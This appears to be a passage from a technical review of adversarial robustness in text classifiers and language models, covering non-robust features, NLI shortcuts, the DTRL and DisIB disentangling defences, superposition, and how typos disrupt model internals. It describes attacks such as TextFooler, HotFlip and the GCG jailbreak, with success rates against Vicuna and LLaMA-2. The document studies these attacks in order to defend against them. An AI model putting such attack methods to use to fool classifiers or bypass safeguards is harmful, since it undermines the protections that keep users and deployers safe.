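Ordinary training teaches a model to use any feature that predicts the label, whether or not the feature is robust. Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a "human phenomenon" because people choose which input changes should not matter, and the training objective does not include that choice.

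### Learning from mislabelled images

To test whether non-robust features really are useful, Ilyas and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 photographs that seemed to have the wrong labels:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on the original photographs.
2. For each photograph they picked a class at random, say "cat" for a picture of a dog, and adjusted the pixels very slightly until the classifier answered "cat".
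3. They stored the adjusted picture, which still looks like a dog, with the label "cat".
4. They trained a new classifier on these pictures only, and tested it on untouched photographs with correct labels.

The new classifier scored 63.3 per cent, compared with 95.3 per cent for ordinary training and 10 per cent for guessing. The visible content of a training picture had no connection with its label, so the classifier must have learned mostly from the tiny adjustments, and what it learned applied to real photographs.

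The adjustments might have added faint but visible cat features to each picture. A second version of the experiment addresses this by giving all pictures of a class the same wrong label. A classifier that relied on visible content would then learn to give each class its wrong label, and would do worse than chance on real photographs. The classifier trained on this version still scored 43.7 per cent on them.

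Another experiment removed the non-robust features. For each training photograph, Ilyas and colleagues started from an unrelated photograph and changed its pixels until an adversarially trained model represented it in the same way as the training photograph. The result should contain little that the robust model does not use. Ordinary training on these pictures gave 48.2 per cent accuracy under a weak attack, compared with 4.5 per cent for ordinary training on the original photographs. This is good evidence that the vulnerability comes partly from the data. But the robust model itself scored 82.5 per cent, so training on the filtered pictures reproduced only part of its robustness, and making them required adversarial training.

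Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that every successful attack exploits a non-robust feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses "adversarial bugs" for attacks that exploit blind spots in one particular set of trained weights. Splitting off non-robust features would not stop these attacks.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) raises a harder problem for the remedy. It proposes that many non-robust features are small pieces of robust ones, such as the nose of a dog. This seems very likely in text. A human reader learns the reviewer's opinion from the word "wonderful", and an attacker changes the letters of that same word. A defence therefore cannot simply discard the word, because it has to preserve the opinion without depending on the exact wording.

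### Shortcuts in text

The closest counterpart in text comes from natural language inference. Crowd workers wrote much of the data by taking a given sentence and inventing one that follows from it, one that might be true and one that contradicts it. In an example from *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), the first sentence describes a woman selling bamboo sticks, and the "might be true" sentence adds that she does so to provide for her family. Adding a motive is an easy way to write such a sentence, so the presence of a motive helps predict the label regardless of the first sentence. A simple classifier given only the second sentence was much more accurate than always guessing the most common label.

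*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) ran this kind of test on ten datasets. On six of them, a model given only one sentence from each pair did better than always guessing the most common label, according to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019). *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar hints in sentences written by language models instead of crowd workers. Classifiers that learned the hints from one model's sentences did better on other models' sentences than on human ones, which suggests that different models leave similar hints.

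A model that reads both sentences can still take a shortcut. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models answer "follows" whenever the second sentence reuses words from the first. The rule works for "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The actor paid the judge". It fails for "The actor was paid by the judge", which uses the same words. They built a test set called HANS from three versions of the rule:

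- **Lexical overlap:** every word of the second sentence appears somewhere in the first.
- **Subsequence:** the second sentence is an unbroken stretch of the first, as "The actor danced" is of "The doctor near the actor danced".
- **Constituent:** the second sentence is a complete grammatical unit of the first, as "The artist slept" is of "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

BERT scored 84 per cent on MNLI, the dataset it had trained on. On HANS it scored 95 to 99 per cent where the overlap shortcut gives the right answer, but 4 to 16 per cent where it gives the wrong one. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and three linguists averaged 97 per cent on a sample. The training data explain much of this, because 2,158 MNLI examples support the overlap shortcut and only 261 contradict it. About half of those 261 have a negation in the first sentence but not the second, so a model can handle them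 with another shortcut.

BERT probably had the grammatical knowledge it needed for HANS. Other tests had found that it distinguishes subjects from objects, yet it scored zero on HANS pairs that swap the two. McCoy and colleagues conclude that training on MNLI did too little to teach it to apply the distinction to inference. This weakens the case for any method that only rearranges a representation, because a model may represent a robust feature and still base its answer on a shortcut.

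Swapping the doctor and the actor changes the correct answer, so most HANS examples do not strictly test small perturbations. But word overlap is also fragile under small perturbations. If an attacker changes "doctor" to "physician" in the second sentence, the overlap falls while the correct answer stays the same.

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 sentence pairs built like those in HANS to the training data, and BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to nearly 100 per cent. When they left some sentence types out of the added data, BERT learned some of the missing types and failed completely on others. On a separate set of comparisons ("the cat is not nastier than the dog"), accuracy rose from 28 to 73 per cent for short sentences but only from 26 to 33 per cent for long ones. Training a model on cases where a shortcut fails therefore helps it mainly with similar cases.

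### How DTRL uses attacked text

Zhao and Mao proposed DTRL (disentangled text representation learning), which uses attacked text to identify what the classifier should ignore. A related image method, from Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Through Disentangled Representations*, extracts a robust part from both the natural and the attacked version of a picture and aligns the two. DTRL does not match versions of a text in this way. It works as follows:

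1. **Attack the training set.** DeepWordBug, which edits characters, and TextFooler, which swaps in synonyms, search for changes that fool an ordinary BERT classifier. On SST-2 they turned 67,000 sentences into about 110,000 altered ones.
2. **Make two representations.** Two small networks turn BERT's vector for each text into two short vectors, r (for robust) and n (for non-robust), each with 24 or 32 numbers.
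3. **Predict the label from r.** This is the usual task, such as positive or negative.
4. **Predict the attack from n.** A second classifier learns to tell natural from attacked text.
5. **Separate the two.** A third network, the discriminator, estimates how much information r and n share, and the rest of the model trains to reduce it.

To classify a new review, only r matters.

The discriminator relies on shuffling, like the one in *Disentangling by Factorising*. A real pair joins r and n from the same text, while a shuffled pair joins r from one text with n from another text in the batch. Shuffling breaks any dependence between them. Let D be the probability, according to the discriminator, that a pair is real. If it sees equally many pairs of both kinds and learns perfectly, then

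D / (1 − D) = p(r, n) / (p(r) p(n)).

The mutual information I(r;n) is the average logarithm of this density ratio over real pairs, so a classifier can estimate it without explicit formulas for the distributions.

For example, suppose r and n are each 0 or 1 with equal probability and agree in 80 per cent of texts. Each matching pair, (0, 0) or (1, 1), makes up 40 per cent of real pairs and 25 per cent of shuffled ones, so D is 0.40/0.65 = 0.62 and the ratio is 1.6. Each mismatched pair makes up 10 per cent of real pairs and 25 per cent of shuffled ones, so the ratio is 0.4. The mutual information is 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4 = 0.19 nats. If r and n were independent, the best discriminator would output D = 0.5 for every pair, and the estimate would be zero.

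A poor discriminator also outputs values near 0.5, so a low estimate can mean either that the parts are independent or that the discriminator missed their dependence. Zhao and Mao found that small batches gave low and unstable accuracy under attack. They also acknowledge that their objective is a loose bound on the quantity they want to control.

### What the second branch identifies

Distinguishing attacked text from natural text is a different task from finding non-robust features. The misspelling "wodnerful" is a clear sign of an attack, but a non-robust feature, as Ilyas and colleagues define it, predicts the sentiment of natural text.

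The two can still coincide. Suppose half the texts are natural and half are attacked, and the attack has removed "wonderful" from all positive reviews but left negative reviews alone. The word then appears in 50 per cent of natural and 10 per cent of attacked texts, so it carries 0.10 nats of information about whether a text is natural. If n captures that difference, the discriminator penalizes r for encoding the word. A feature that covers all words of praise would be equally common in both halves and would not incur the penalty, so DTRL would work as its designers intend.

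Now suppose the attack also inserts "wonderful" into negative reviews, so that 20 per cent of attacked positive reviews and 80 per cent of attacked negative ones contain it. The word's link to the label has reversed, but half of all texts contain it both before and after the attack. Its presence therefore doesn't indicate whether a text is natural, and separating r from information about whether a text is natural would not remove the word from r. A task classifier that trains on the attacked reviews with their true labels would learn not to rely on the word, but that is plain data augmentation and needs no second branch.

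The DTRL paper is unclear about whether the task classifier trains on attacked text. In the printed algorithm, the classifier receives only the original texts. But the description of the ablation study implies that it also trains on attacked text, because it treats DTRL without the second classifier and the discriminator as the same as plain augmentation.

### DTRL's results on attacks seen in training

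The most informative comparison is between DTRL and plain augmentation with attacked examples, because part of DTRL's advantage over ordinary BERT comes from training on those examples. The table shows percentage accuracy on SST-2, MR (another set of short film reviews) and the inference dataset SNLI.

| Dataset | Model | Clean | DeepWordBug | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | BERT | 92.4 | 17.7 | 4.4 |
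| SST-2 | Plain augmentation | 93.5 | 24.4 | 8.3 |
| SST-2 | DTRL | 92.2 | 40.8 | 17.8 |
| MR | BERT | 86.5 | 15.3 | 4.4 |
| MR | Plain augmentation | 82.8 | 16.6 | 7.1 |
| MR | DTRL | 87.0 | 35.0 | 19.3 |
| SNLI | BERT | 89.1 | 6.6 | 1.7 |
| SNLI | Plain augmentation | 89.6 | 17.0 | 5.1 |
| SNLI | DTRL | 89.7 | 24.1 | 14.6 |

DTRL outperformed augmentation by 7 to 18 points under both attacks on every dataset, and its clean accuracy stayed close to BERT's. The attacked examples alone cannot explain this advantage. But TextFooler still succeeded against DTRL on more than four in five sentences.

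The gain over augmentation could come from the attack classifier, the discriminator, the additional layers or the very short vectors. Zhao and Mao never removed the discriminator by itself, so their results do not isolate the effect of separating r from n. This gap is serious because additional layers without any penalty produced more than half of VIBERT's improvement on small datasets. Plots of the learned vectors also suggest that the separation was incomplete, because r still placed natural and attacked texts in separate groups.

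Zhao and Mao chose the best version of each model by its test-set accuracy, which tends to inflate scores. They did this for every method, and the inflation is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

One comparison gives some independent support to the idea of disentangling. Zhao and Mao adapted DisenIB to text and trained it without attacked examples. DisenIB is an image method that learns its second representation by reconstructing the input. On SST-2 it scored 29.8 per cent under DeepWordBug and 8.7 per cent under TextFooler, at least as good as augmentation. Its clean accuracy was about three points lower.

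### DTRL against unseen attacks

If r contained only robust features, DTRL should also resist attacks not used in its training. Zhao and Mao tested four such attacks. PWWS takes synonyms from WordNet and PSO from HowNet, both dictionaries of word meanings. IGA takes them from the same word vectors as TextFooler, and TextBugger combines character edits with word swaps. The table gives DTRL's gain over BERT in percentage points.

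| Attack | Seen in training | SST-2 | MR | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | yes | 23.1 | 19.7 | 17.5 |
| TextFooler | yes | 13.4 | 14.9 | 12.9 |
| PWWS | no | 8.0 | 15.3 | 4.9 |
| IGA | no | 1.8 | 18.9 | 4.7 |
| TextBugger | no | 1.8 | 2.2 | 5.3 |
| PSO | no | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

Accuracy improved in all twelve comparisons against unseen attacks, which would be surprising if nothing had transferred. Most of the gains are small, however. A gain of 1.8 points on SST-2 is about 16 of the 872 test sentences, little more than the standard error of a single score. On MR, two of the gains are as large as those against the attacks used in training.

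Similarity between attacks explains only some of this pattern. IGA uses TextFooler's synonyms, so protection against TextFooler should carry over to IGA. It did on MR, but hardly at all on SST-2. TextBugger makes both kinds of change that DTRL had trained on, yet the gains against it were small. A developer could not predict from these results how well DTRL would resist a new attack. Zhao and Mao also do not report how plain augmentation did against the unseen attacks, so the transfer on MR might come entirely from training on attacked examples, not from disentangling.

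### DisIB

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Text Defense*, took DisenIB's approach further and trained their text classifiers without attacked examples. Their method, DisIB, also produces a robust vector r and a non-robust vector n, but n has to hold whatever the label leaves unexplained. Training minimises

−I(y;r) − I(x;n,y) + I(n;r).

The first term trains r to predict the label. The second trains a network, called the reconstructor, to rebuild the input from n and the correct label. Because the reconstructor already has the label, n does not need to contain the sentiment and can encode everything else. A network cannot adjust separate words gradually, so the reconstructor rebuilds the average of the text's word vectors, which ignores word order. The third term uses a discriminator on shuffled pairs, as in DTRL. After training, only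 the branch that produces r is used.

Xu and colleagues expect r to keep robust features that a bottleneck would lose, because no direct penalty applies to the information r holds about the input.

But separating the label from everything else does not separate robust from non-robust features. Suppose every positive training review contains both "wonderful" and some other word of praise, and no negative review contains either. One encoder could set r by detecting "wonderful" and another by detecting the other words. Both would produce the same r for every training text, so each of the objective's three terms would be the same for both encoders, but an attacker who replaces "wonderful" would fool only the first. Training on natural text cannot distinguish features that always occur together in that text. DisIB's objective does not specify which changes an attacker may make, so anything that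 favors the second encoder must come from elsewhere, such as BERT's pretraining or the noise that DisIB adds to r.

### DisIB's results

Xu and colleagues compared DisIB with the bottleneck that Zhang and colleagues placed after BERT's last layer, and with their own runs of DTRL. The table gives accuracy under attack in per cent, and its last column adds FreeLB, a form of adversarial training that perturbs word vectors.

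| Dataset | Attack | BERT | DTRL | Bottleneck | DisIB | DisIB + FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | TextFooler | 18.0 | 69.5 | 70.8 | 78.0 | 87.7 |
| AG News | PWWS | 38.9 | 77.0 | 73.5 | 80.6 | 88.4 |
| SST-2 | TextFooler | 5.6 | 17.7 | 24.2 | 29.1 | 45.7 |
| SST-2 | PWWS | 12.9 | 26.8 | 32.4 | 36.0 | 51.3 |
| MR | TextFooler | 8.7 | 13.1 | 20.6 | 31.4 | 42.4 |
| MR | PWWS | 16.0 | 21.5 | 25.2 | 43.0 | 51.6 |
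| IMDB | TextFooler | 1.2 | 42.7 | 57.4 | 71.6 | 84.6 |
| IMDB | PWWS | 1.8 | 42.8 | 53.2 | 46.8 | 62.6 |

Counting the DeepWordBug and TextBugger results, DisIB beat the bottleneck in 15 of 16 comparisons, and its average lead across all 16 was about nine points. The exception is IMDB under PWWS, where DisIB scored 46.8 per cent and the bottleneck 53.2. RSMI, a defence that combines random noise with masked words, scored 54.6. With 500 reviews, the 6.4-point gap between DisIB and the bottleneck is about twice its standard error, so it may be real. It is odd because DisIB beat the bottleneck by 14 points on the same dataset under TextFooler, which, like PWWS, swaps in synonyms.

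DisIB's advantage over the bottleneck also depends on the language model. When RoBERTa replaced BERT on AG News, DisIB scored 75.9 per cent under TextFooler and the bottleneck scored 75.5, although DisIB still led by almost eight points under DeepWordBug. On IMDB, a recent adversarial training method called FAT nearly matched DisIB under TextFooler (70.8 against 71.6 per cent) and beat it under TextBugger (75.0 against 70.2).

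The ablation study is the best test of whether disentangling produced these gains. Its scores closely match those for SST-2 in the main results, so it presumably used that dataset. Averaged over the four attacks, the versions compare as follows:

| Version | Average accuracy under attack (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Full DisIB | 37.4 |
| Without the discriminator | 32.9 |
| Without the reconstructor | 32.4 |
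| Without the whole second branch | 34.9 |

Removing the discriminator lowers the score by 4.5 points, and removing the whole second branch lowers it by 2.5. (These figures are from Xu and colleagues' table; their text gives 3.6 and 2.0.) Ordinary BERT averages 15.8 per cent on SST-2 under the same attacks. The full method improves on that by 21.6 points, and the version without the second branch, which does no disentangling, improves on it by 19.1.

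The differences among the reduced versions also indicate how noisy the scores are. In the printed algorithm, the two branches have separate encoders, and only the discriminator connects them. Without the discriminator, the second branch should have no effect on r, so removing the rest of that branch should not change the scores. But the scores differ by 2.0 points. If that difference comes from randomness in training, the benefit of disentangling is a few points, with an uncertainty almost as large. The printed formulas are also inconsistent about whether the discriminator should maximise or minimise its objective. On one reading, training would increase the information that r and n share, so anyone reimplementing DisIB would have to check the sign.

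The remaining branch has an encoder, a layer of random noise and a classifier. The noise is strong, with a standard deviation of 30 in every coordinate of r, and larger and smaller values both worked worse. Xu and colleagues do not say whether the model still adds noise when it classifies new text. If it does, some of the protection may come from misleading the attack, as with AdvFooler.

Xu and colleagues also applied DisIB to two chat models from 2023, Vicuna and LLaMA-2, to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with harmful requests. This time they trained on attacked prompts, 100 from each attack method. DisIB lowered the success rate of GCG, an automated attack, from 100 to 72 per cent on Vicuna and from 32 to 24 per cent on LLaMA-2. This was only slightly better than the bottleneck, which lowered the rates to 74 and 28 per cent. The models still answered harmless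 questions.

They acknowledge that training two branches takes a lot of computation and memory, especially for large language models, and that they have not sufficiently tested languages other than English.

### Separating names from their context

Researchers have also used disentangling to build better attacks for adversarial training. Jin, Vinzamuri and colleagues did this in *Adversarial Named-Entity Recognition with Word Attributions and Disentanglement* for models that find the names of people, places and organisations. In "Ronaldo will play nine matches against Manchester United", such a model should mark "Ronaldo" as a person and "Manchester United" as an organisation. An attack might replace "matches" with "games", or "Ronaldo" with "Messi", without changing the correct labels.

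Jin and colleagues rank words by their influence on the model's output to choose which word to replace. On the CoNLL-2003 dataset, 98.9 per cent of the top-ranked words were context words such as "matches", although such words make up only 83.2 per cent of the text. Attacks based on this ranking would hardly ever test the names.

To fix this, they learn new name vectors that reveal as little as possible about the context. An encoder compresses the name vectors and a decoder rebuilds them, while a discriminator tries to recover the context from the compressed version. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises recovery of the context. With the new vectors, context words made up 81.3 per cent of the top-ranked words, close to their share of the text, and the attack's success rate when replacing one word rose from 25 to 36 per cent.

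Jin and colleagues then retrained the model on the new attacks. Its F1 score under attack, which combines the share of names it finds with the share of its answers that are correct, rose by about 8 per cent on CoNLL-2003 and 18 per cent on a second dataset, OntoNotes. Training on BERT-Attack examples raised the CoNLL-2003 score by 5 per cent, so the new attacks were somewhat better training data. Jin and colleagues used the disentangled vectors only to choose the attacks, and the retrained model kept an ordinary representation. They did not retrain the model on attacks from their own method without the disentangling step, which would have measured how much that step contributed.

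## The view that features interfere inside the model

DTRL and DisIB try to keep fragile features out of the prediction. Another explanation of why models fail under small perturbations is that even a sound feature can be easy to attack if it shares dimensions with unrelated features. A language model can represent far more features than its vectors have dimensions, so features have to share them, which researchers call superposition. An attacker can then change how strongly one feature appears to be active by slightly activating others that overlap with it. If so, reducing the harmful overlaps should make the model more robust, for example by giving it more dimensions or fewer features.

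### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a model represents three features of a film review (praise, horror and subtitles) with only two numbers. It gives each feature a direction, and the most even arrangement puts the directions 120 degrees apart:

praise = (1, 0), horror = (−0.5, 0.87), subtitles = (−0.5, −0.87).

The representation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. To read a feature, the model takes the dot product of the representation with that feature's direction. Two directions 120 degrees apart have a dot product of −0.5, so a review with praise at strength 1 and nothing else gives readings of 1 for praise and −0.5 for each of the others. In general,

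reading of feature j = aj + Σ ai (vj · vi),

where a is a strength, v is a direction, and the sum runs over all the other features. This sum is the interference.

Interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that most inputs contain few of them. When only praise is active, the model can set the negative readings to zero and recover the right answer. But if the text also activates horror and subtitles at strength 0.4 each, the reading for praise falls from 1 to 0.6, even though the reviewer's opinion is the same. If all three have strength 1, they cancel and every reading is zero.

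Larger models have more features with smaller overlaps, but the errors can still add up. Suppose 100 features each have a dot product of −0.1 with praise, and an attacker raises each by 0.05. Each one lowers the reading for praise by only 0.005, but together they lower it by 0.5. An attacker can search for such a combination even though ordinary text would rarely activate it.

On this account, a feature's fragility depends on how the model stores it. The same feature could be robust in a model that stores it at right angles to everything the decision depends on, and fragile in another model. In the theory of robust and non-robust features, by contrast, fragility is a fixed property of the feature.

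### Toy models

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and rebuild all 100. To vary the amount of superposition, they trained 30 networks at different levels of sparsity, because a network packs in more features when each one is rarer in the training data. They then attacked each network with small changes to its input, chosen to increase the error in the rebuilt features. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable. The correlation between superposition and vulnerability was about 0.99 with an attack from earlier work by Elhage and colleagues.

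Gorton and Lewis then tested whether adversarial training affects superposition. Networks trained on equal parts clean and attacked inputs had fewer features per dimension than ordinary networks, and about half the average overlap between features. Both results are causal, since Gorton and Lewis changed one quantity and measured the other. The evidence that superposition affects robustness is slightly weaker, because changing the sparsity also changes the test inputs.

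The amount of superposition only partly explained vulnerability, and the arrangement of the features seems to matter too. Networks that stored features in opposite pairs were less vulnerable than the trend predicted, and so were networks with adversarial training.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the arrangement directly. Their toy network receives evidence for several classes and has to name the class with the most. They can recompute the correct answer after any change to the input, so they know whether an attack has fooled the network or really changed the answer. The most efficient attack from class j to class k changes each input i in proportion to

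vi · (wk − wj),

where vi is the direction in which the network stores that input, and wj and wk are the directions from which it reads the two classes. In the 120-degree arrangement, a third class overlaps equally with the other two, so the attack leaves it alone. But suppose the first two classes lie at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the third at (0.71, −0.71). Evidence for the third class then raises the reading for the first and lowers the reading for the second, and an attacker can use it to switch the answer. Attacks that a standard gradient search found matched the formula closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97.

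The table shows accuracy under attack, in per cent, as the network has to fit more classes into each dimension.

| Size of network | One class per dimension | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7 | 75.8 | 31.0 | 11.1 |
| Five dimensions | 92.0 | 87.2 | 59.0 | 33.5 |

The number of classes alone can't explain the fall, although more classes do make any classifier easier to confuse. Eight classes in two dimensions gave 11.1 per cent, while ten classes in five dimensions gave 87.2 per cent.

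Attacks also transferred more often between networks with similar feature arrangements. An attack on one network fooled another 98 per cent of the time when correlations in the training data led the networks to nearly the same arrangement, compared with 5 per cent when the data left the arrangement to chance.

### Image networks

Nobody can set the amount of superposition in a full-sized network, so Gorton and Lewis tested only whether robustness affects it. They compared versions of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, with different amounts of adversarial training. Their proxy for superposition was the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that approximates a model's internal activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. The SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpret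 as less superposition. They know of no other explanation, but activations that vary in fewer ways would also be easier to reconstruct.

Attacked images also activated more SAE features. In the last stage of the network, a strong attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, while a weaker one-step attack raised it only to 128.

Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the final layer of an image classifier and varied its width. On CIFAR-10, the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would affect classes other than the original and the target. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten.

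However, widening the layer from two dimensions to ten hardly protected the network. Average overlap fell from 0.61 to 0.12, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5 to 13.8 per cent, while clean accuracy rose from 57.6 to 89.1. Stevinson and colleagues take this as evidence that the vulnerability is not simply a lack of capacity. It also suggests that the attacks did not depend on interference in this layer. Interference in earlier layers may have been enough, or the attacks may have exploited some other weakness. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, and the toy models support that.

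The information bottleneck also relies on narrow layers, but it seems to have the opposite effect. Zhang and colleagues cut BERT's output from 768 numbers to 100 or 200 and made the model more robust. Fewer dimensions should increase interference if the network keeps the same features. The two results are therefore consistent only if the bottleneck also removes many features, and neither study measured whether it does.

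*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) weakens the claim that robustness requires less superposition. It uses the entropy of SAE activations to estimate how many dimensions a layer would need to store its features without interference. Adversarial training reduced superposition when the task was hard for the network's size, but on simple tasks it could increase the number of features instead.

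Neither Gorton and Lewis nor Stevinson and colleagues tested text. Their results may not apply to it, because an attack on an image can shift many features by tiny amounts, whereas a typo replaces whole tokens.

### How a typo changes the tokens

A tokenizer typically builds its vocabulary from character sequences that are common in a large sample of text. A word like "wonderful" usually has its own token, and training has adjusted that token's vector over a huge number of examples. "Wodnerful" is too rare to have one, so the tokenizer splits it into shorter pieces, perhaps "w", "od", "ner" and "ful". The model receives four vectors, none of which stands for praise, and has to recover the word from their combination. Every later token also shifts three positions.

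Odd capitals, as in "wONDERFUL", can do the same. A common synonym usually causes less trouble, because it has its own familiar token.

Zhu and colleagues attributed most of the accuracy loss they measured to such fragments. Interference may be part of the reason. A fragment like "ner" occurs in many unrelated words and names, so it may activate features that overlap with the one for praise. This explanation is plausible but still a hypothesis, because the experiments on superposition did not involve tokens.

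### Six perturbations, layer by layer

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, altered 300 Wikipedia passages in six ways and recorded what happened inside GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. They also tested three larger versions of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models. The table gives two measures for the smallest GPT-2. Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives each next token. The loss on clean text is 3.92, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 2 per cent. Output change is the share of the model's continuation that differs from the one it writes after clean text.

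| Perturbation | Loss at 5% | Loss at 30% | Output change at 5% | Output change at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 6.10 | 7.21 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| Keyboard typos | 5.91 | 7.19 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Random tokens | 4.81 | 8.57 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Random words | 4.67 | 7.38 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| Synonyms | 4.21 | 5.43 | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Shuffled tokens | 4.37 | 6.02 | 0.11 | 0.39 |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the rate applies to characters in some and to words or tokens in others. If each character has a 5 per cent chance of changing, about 37 per cent of nine-letter words contain an error, so the damage is much heavier in the typo row than in the synonym row. Random tokens and random words can change what a passage means, so they are not small perturbations.

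Chan and colleagues compared the layers using centred kernel alignment, a similarity score that is 1 when two sets of activations have the same geometry apart from rotation and scale. Similarity to the clean activations generally fell as the perturbation rate rose, and was lowest for random characters and typos. It stayed fairly high for shuffled tokens. They also estimated the intrinsic dimension of the activations, roughly the number of independent directions in which neighbouring points vary. At higher rates, random characters and typos lowered this dimension in the early layers, while random tokens raised it more than any other perturbation.

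These measurements can't show where a typo disrupts the model. The similarity score compares activations position by position, but a typo that adds tokens shifts every later token, so the fortieth token of the altered passage may belong to a different word from the fortieth token of the clean one. As Chan and colleagues acknowledge, the low similarity for typos therefore reflects both a real change in the representation and a mismatch between words.

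They avoided this problem when they studied attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They ran GPT-2 on an altered passage but replaced one head's output with its output from the clean passage, a technique called activation patching. If the loss is 3.9 on clean text, 8.6 on altered text and 8.1 after patching, then patching that head has reversed about 11 per cent of the increase in loss. They did this only for passages altered with random or shuffled tokens, which leave the number of tokens unchanged.

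Patching helped most for heads that tend to copy, meaning that they raise the probability of whatever token they attend to. Across GPT-2's 144 heads, the correlation between a head's copying score and the loss recovered by patching it was 0.74 for random tokens and 0.60 for shuffled ones. It remained positive after Chan and colleagues controlled for the head's layer and the size of its weights. Copying heads may have more influence on the output in general, so this doesn't establish that copying is what breaks. It also isn't direct evidence about typos.

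The pattern held only partly across model families. Typos changed the intrinsic dimension of later layers in broadly similar ways in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5, but Qwen2.5 showed larger increases in early layers. Random tokens raised the loss more in Qwen2.5, while shuffling raised it more in GPT-2. Chan and colleagues did not compare layer similarity or attention heads across the two families.

In all six models, an attack called HotFlip, which uses gradients to choose harmful replacement tokens, raised the loss more than random tokens in the same positions. At a replacement rate of 30 per cent, the smallest GPT-2 had a loss of 11.03 under HotFlip and 8.52 with random tokens. The loss therefore depends on which replacement tokens are used as well as how many. The interference account predicts this, but so do most other accounts of adversarial attacks.

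### Typos and extra features

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, used SAEs to count how many features a text activates. An SAE takes a vector x from inside the model and computes

z = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Dz,

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each number in z is the strength of one feature, and each column of D is that feature's direction. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂, plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths, so the SAE tries to rebuild x from few features. For Llama 3.1 8B, it turns 4,096 numbers into 65,536 possible features.

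They first trained a small GPT-2-style model on simple children's stories without typos. The model reads one character at a time, so a typo cannot break a word into unfamiliar tokens. When every word contained a typo, the stories still activated nearly 30 per cent more distinct features in the sixth layer. Typos therefore also disturb representations in ways that don't depend on fragmented tokens.

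Suresh and colleagues regard the extra features as largely spurious, but some may be legitimate, because a misspelt story contains something the clean one lacks. In the toy experiment, the SAE was trained only on clean text, so other extra features may appear because it encodes unfamiliar activations poorly.

They then added typos to questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. With 5 per cent of words misspelt, accuracy fell from 66.7 to 51.0 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, from 82.1 to 74.9 for GPT-4o mini, and from 91.3 to 86.5 for GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model. The number of active features in Llama rose as its accuracy fell. This correlation doesn't show that the additional features caused the errors, since typos could cause both.

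Suresh and colleagues also used the feature counts to help choose training data. They scored each misspelt story by adding the SAE's reconstruction error to a measure of how unusual the story's active features were. A feature active in 1 per cent of training examples adds ln 99, or about 4.6, to this measure per unit of activation strength, while one active in half of them adds nothing. They sorted the stories into ten groups by score and fine-tuned the small GPT-2 on each group separately.

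Training on the higher-scoring stories gave about 3 per cent lower loss on new misspelt stories than training on the lowest-scoring group, but the lowest group is a weak baseline. When 80 per cent of words were misspelt, the best groups were only about 1 per cent better than the average of all ten. The method made GPT-2 somewhat more robust, and it selected better examples than two standard measures of unusual text. On Llama the gains were minimal, probably because Llama had already seen many typos in training.

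In a further experiment, Suresh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to move its features for error-filled speech transcripts towards its average features for the clean passages. Its score on questions about the transcripts rose from 49.5 to 58.3 per cent, but its score on the clean passages also rose, from 60.0 to 67.9 per cent, so the gap narrowed only from 10.5 to 9.6 points. Most of the gain was therefore a general improvement at the task, which ordinary fine-tuning on the same passages might also have produced.

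### Why the loss on MMLU is so large

Llama 3.1 8B lost 15.7 points on MMLU when one word in twenty was misspelt. In Brittlebench, the most damaging word-level change lowered the same model's score by 9.4 points, even though the benchmark's default typo setting gives each word a 50 per cent chance of an error. Suresh and colleagues do not explain the difference, but their results suggest some partial explanations.

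Llama had more accuracy to lose on MMLU, where it started 41.7 points above chance and lost 38 per cent of that margin. In Brittlebench it started only 18.5 points above chance and lost about half of that margin. The two losses look more alike when measured this way, but this doesn't explain why so few typos were enough.

Memorisation may explain that. MMLU is an old public test, and a model that has seen a question in training may recall the answer from the exact wording. A single typo can disrupt that recall. Suresh and colleagues repeated the experiment on MMLU-CF, a version designed to exclude questions that models have already seen. Llama's score fell from 53.7 to 46.3 per cent when 75 per cent of words were misspelt, less than half the loss caused by misspelling 5 per cent of words on MMLU.

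The way the loss grows fits this explanation. GPT-4o mini lost 7.3 points on MMLU when 5 per cent of words contained typos, and only another 6.1 when the share rose to 75 per cent. If each typo just made a question a little harder to understand, the loss should have grown more steadily, as it did in Zhu and colleagues' mathematics tests. But a small difference in how the clean and altered questions were presented could cause the same sudden drop. Memorisation is unlikely to be the full explanation, because Brittlebench uses well-known public tests too.

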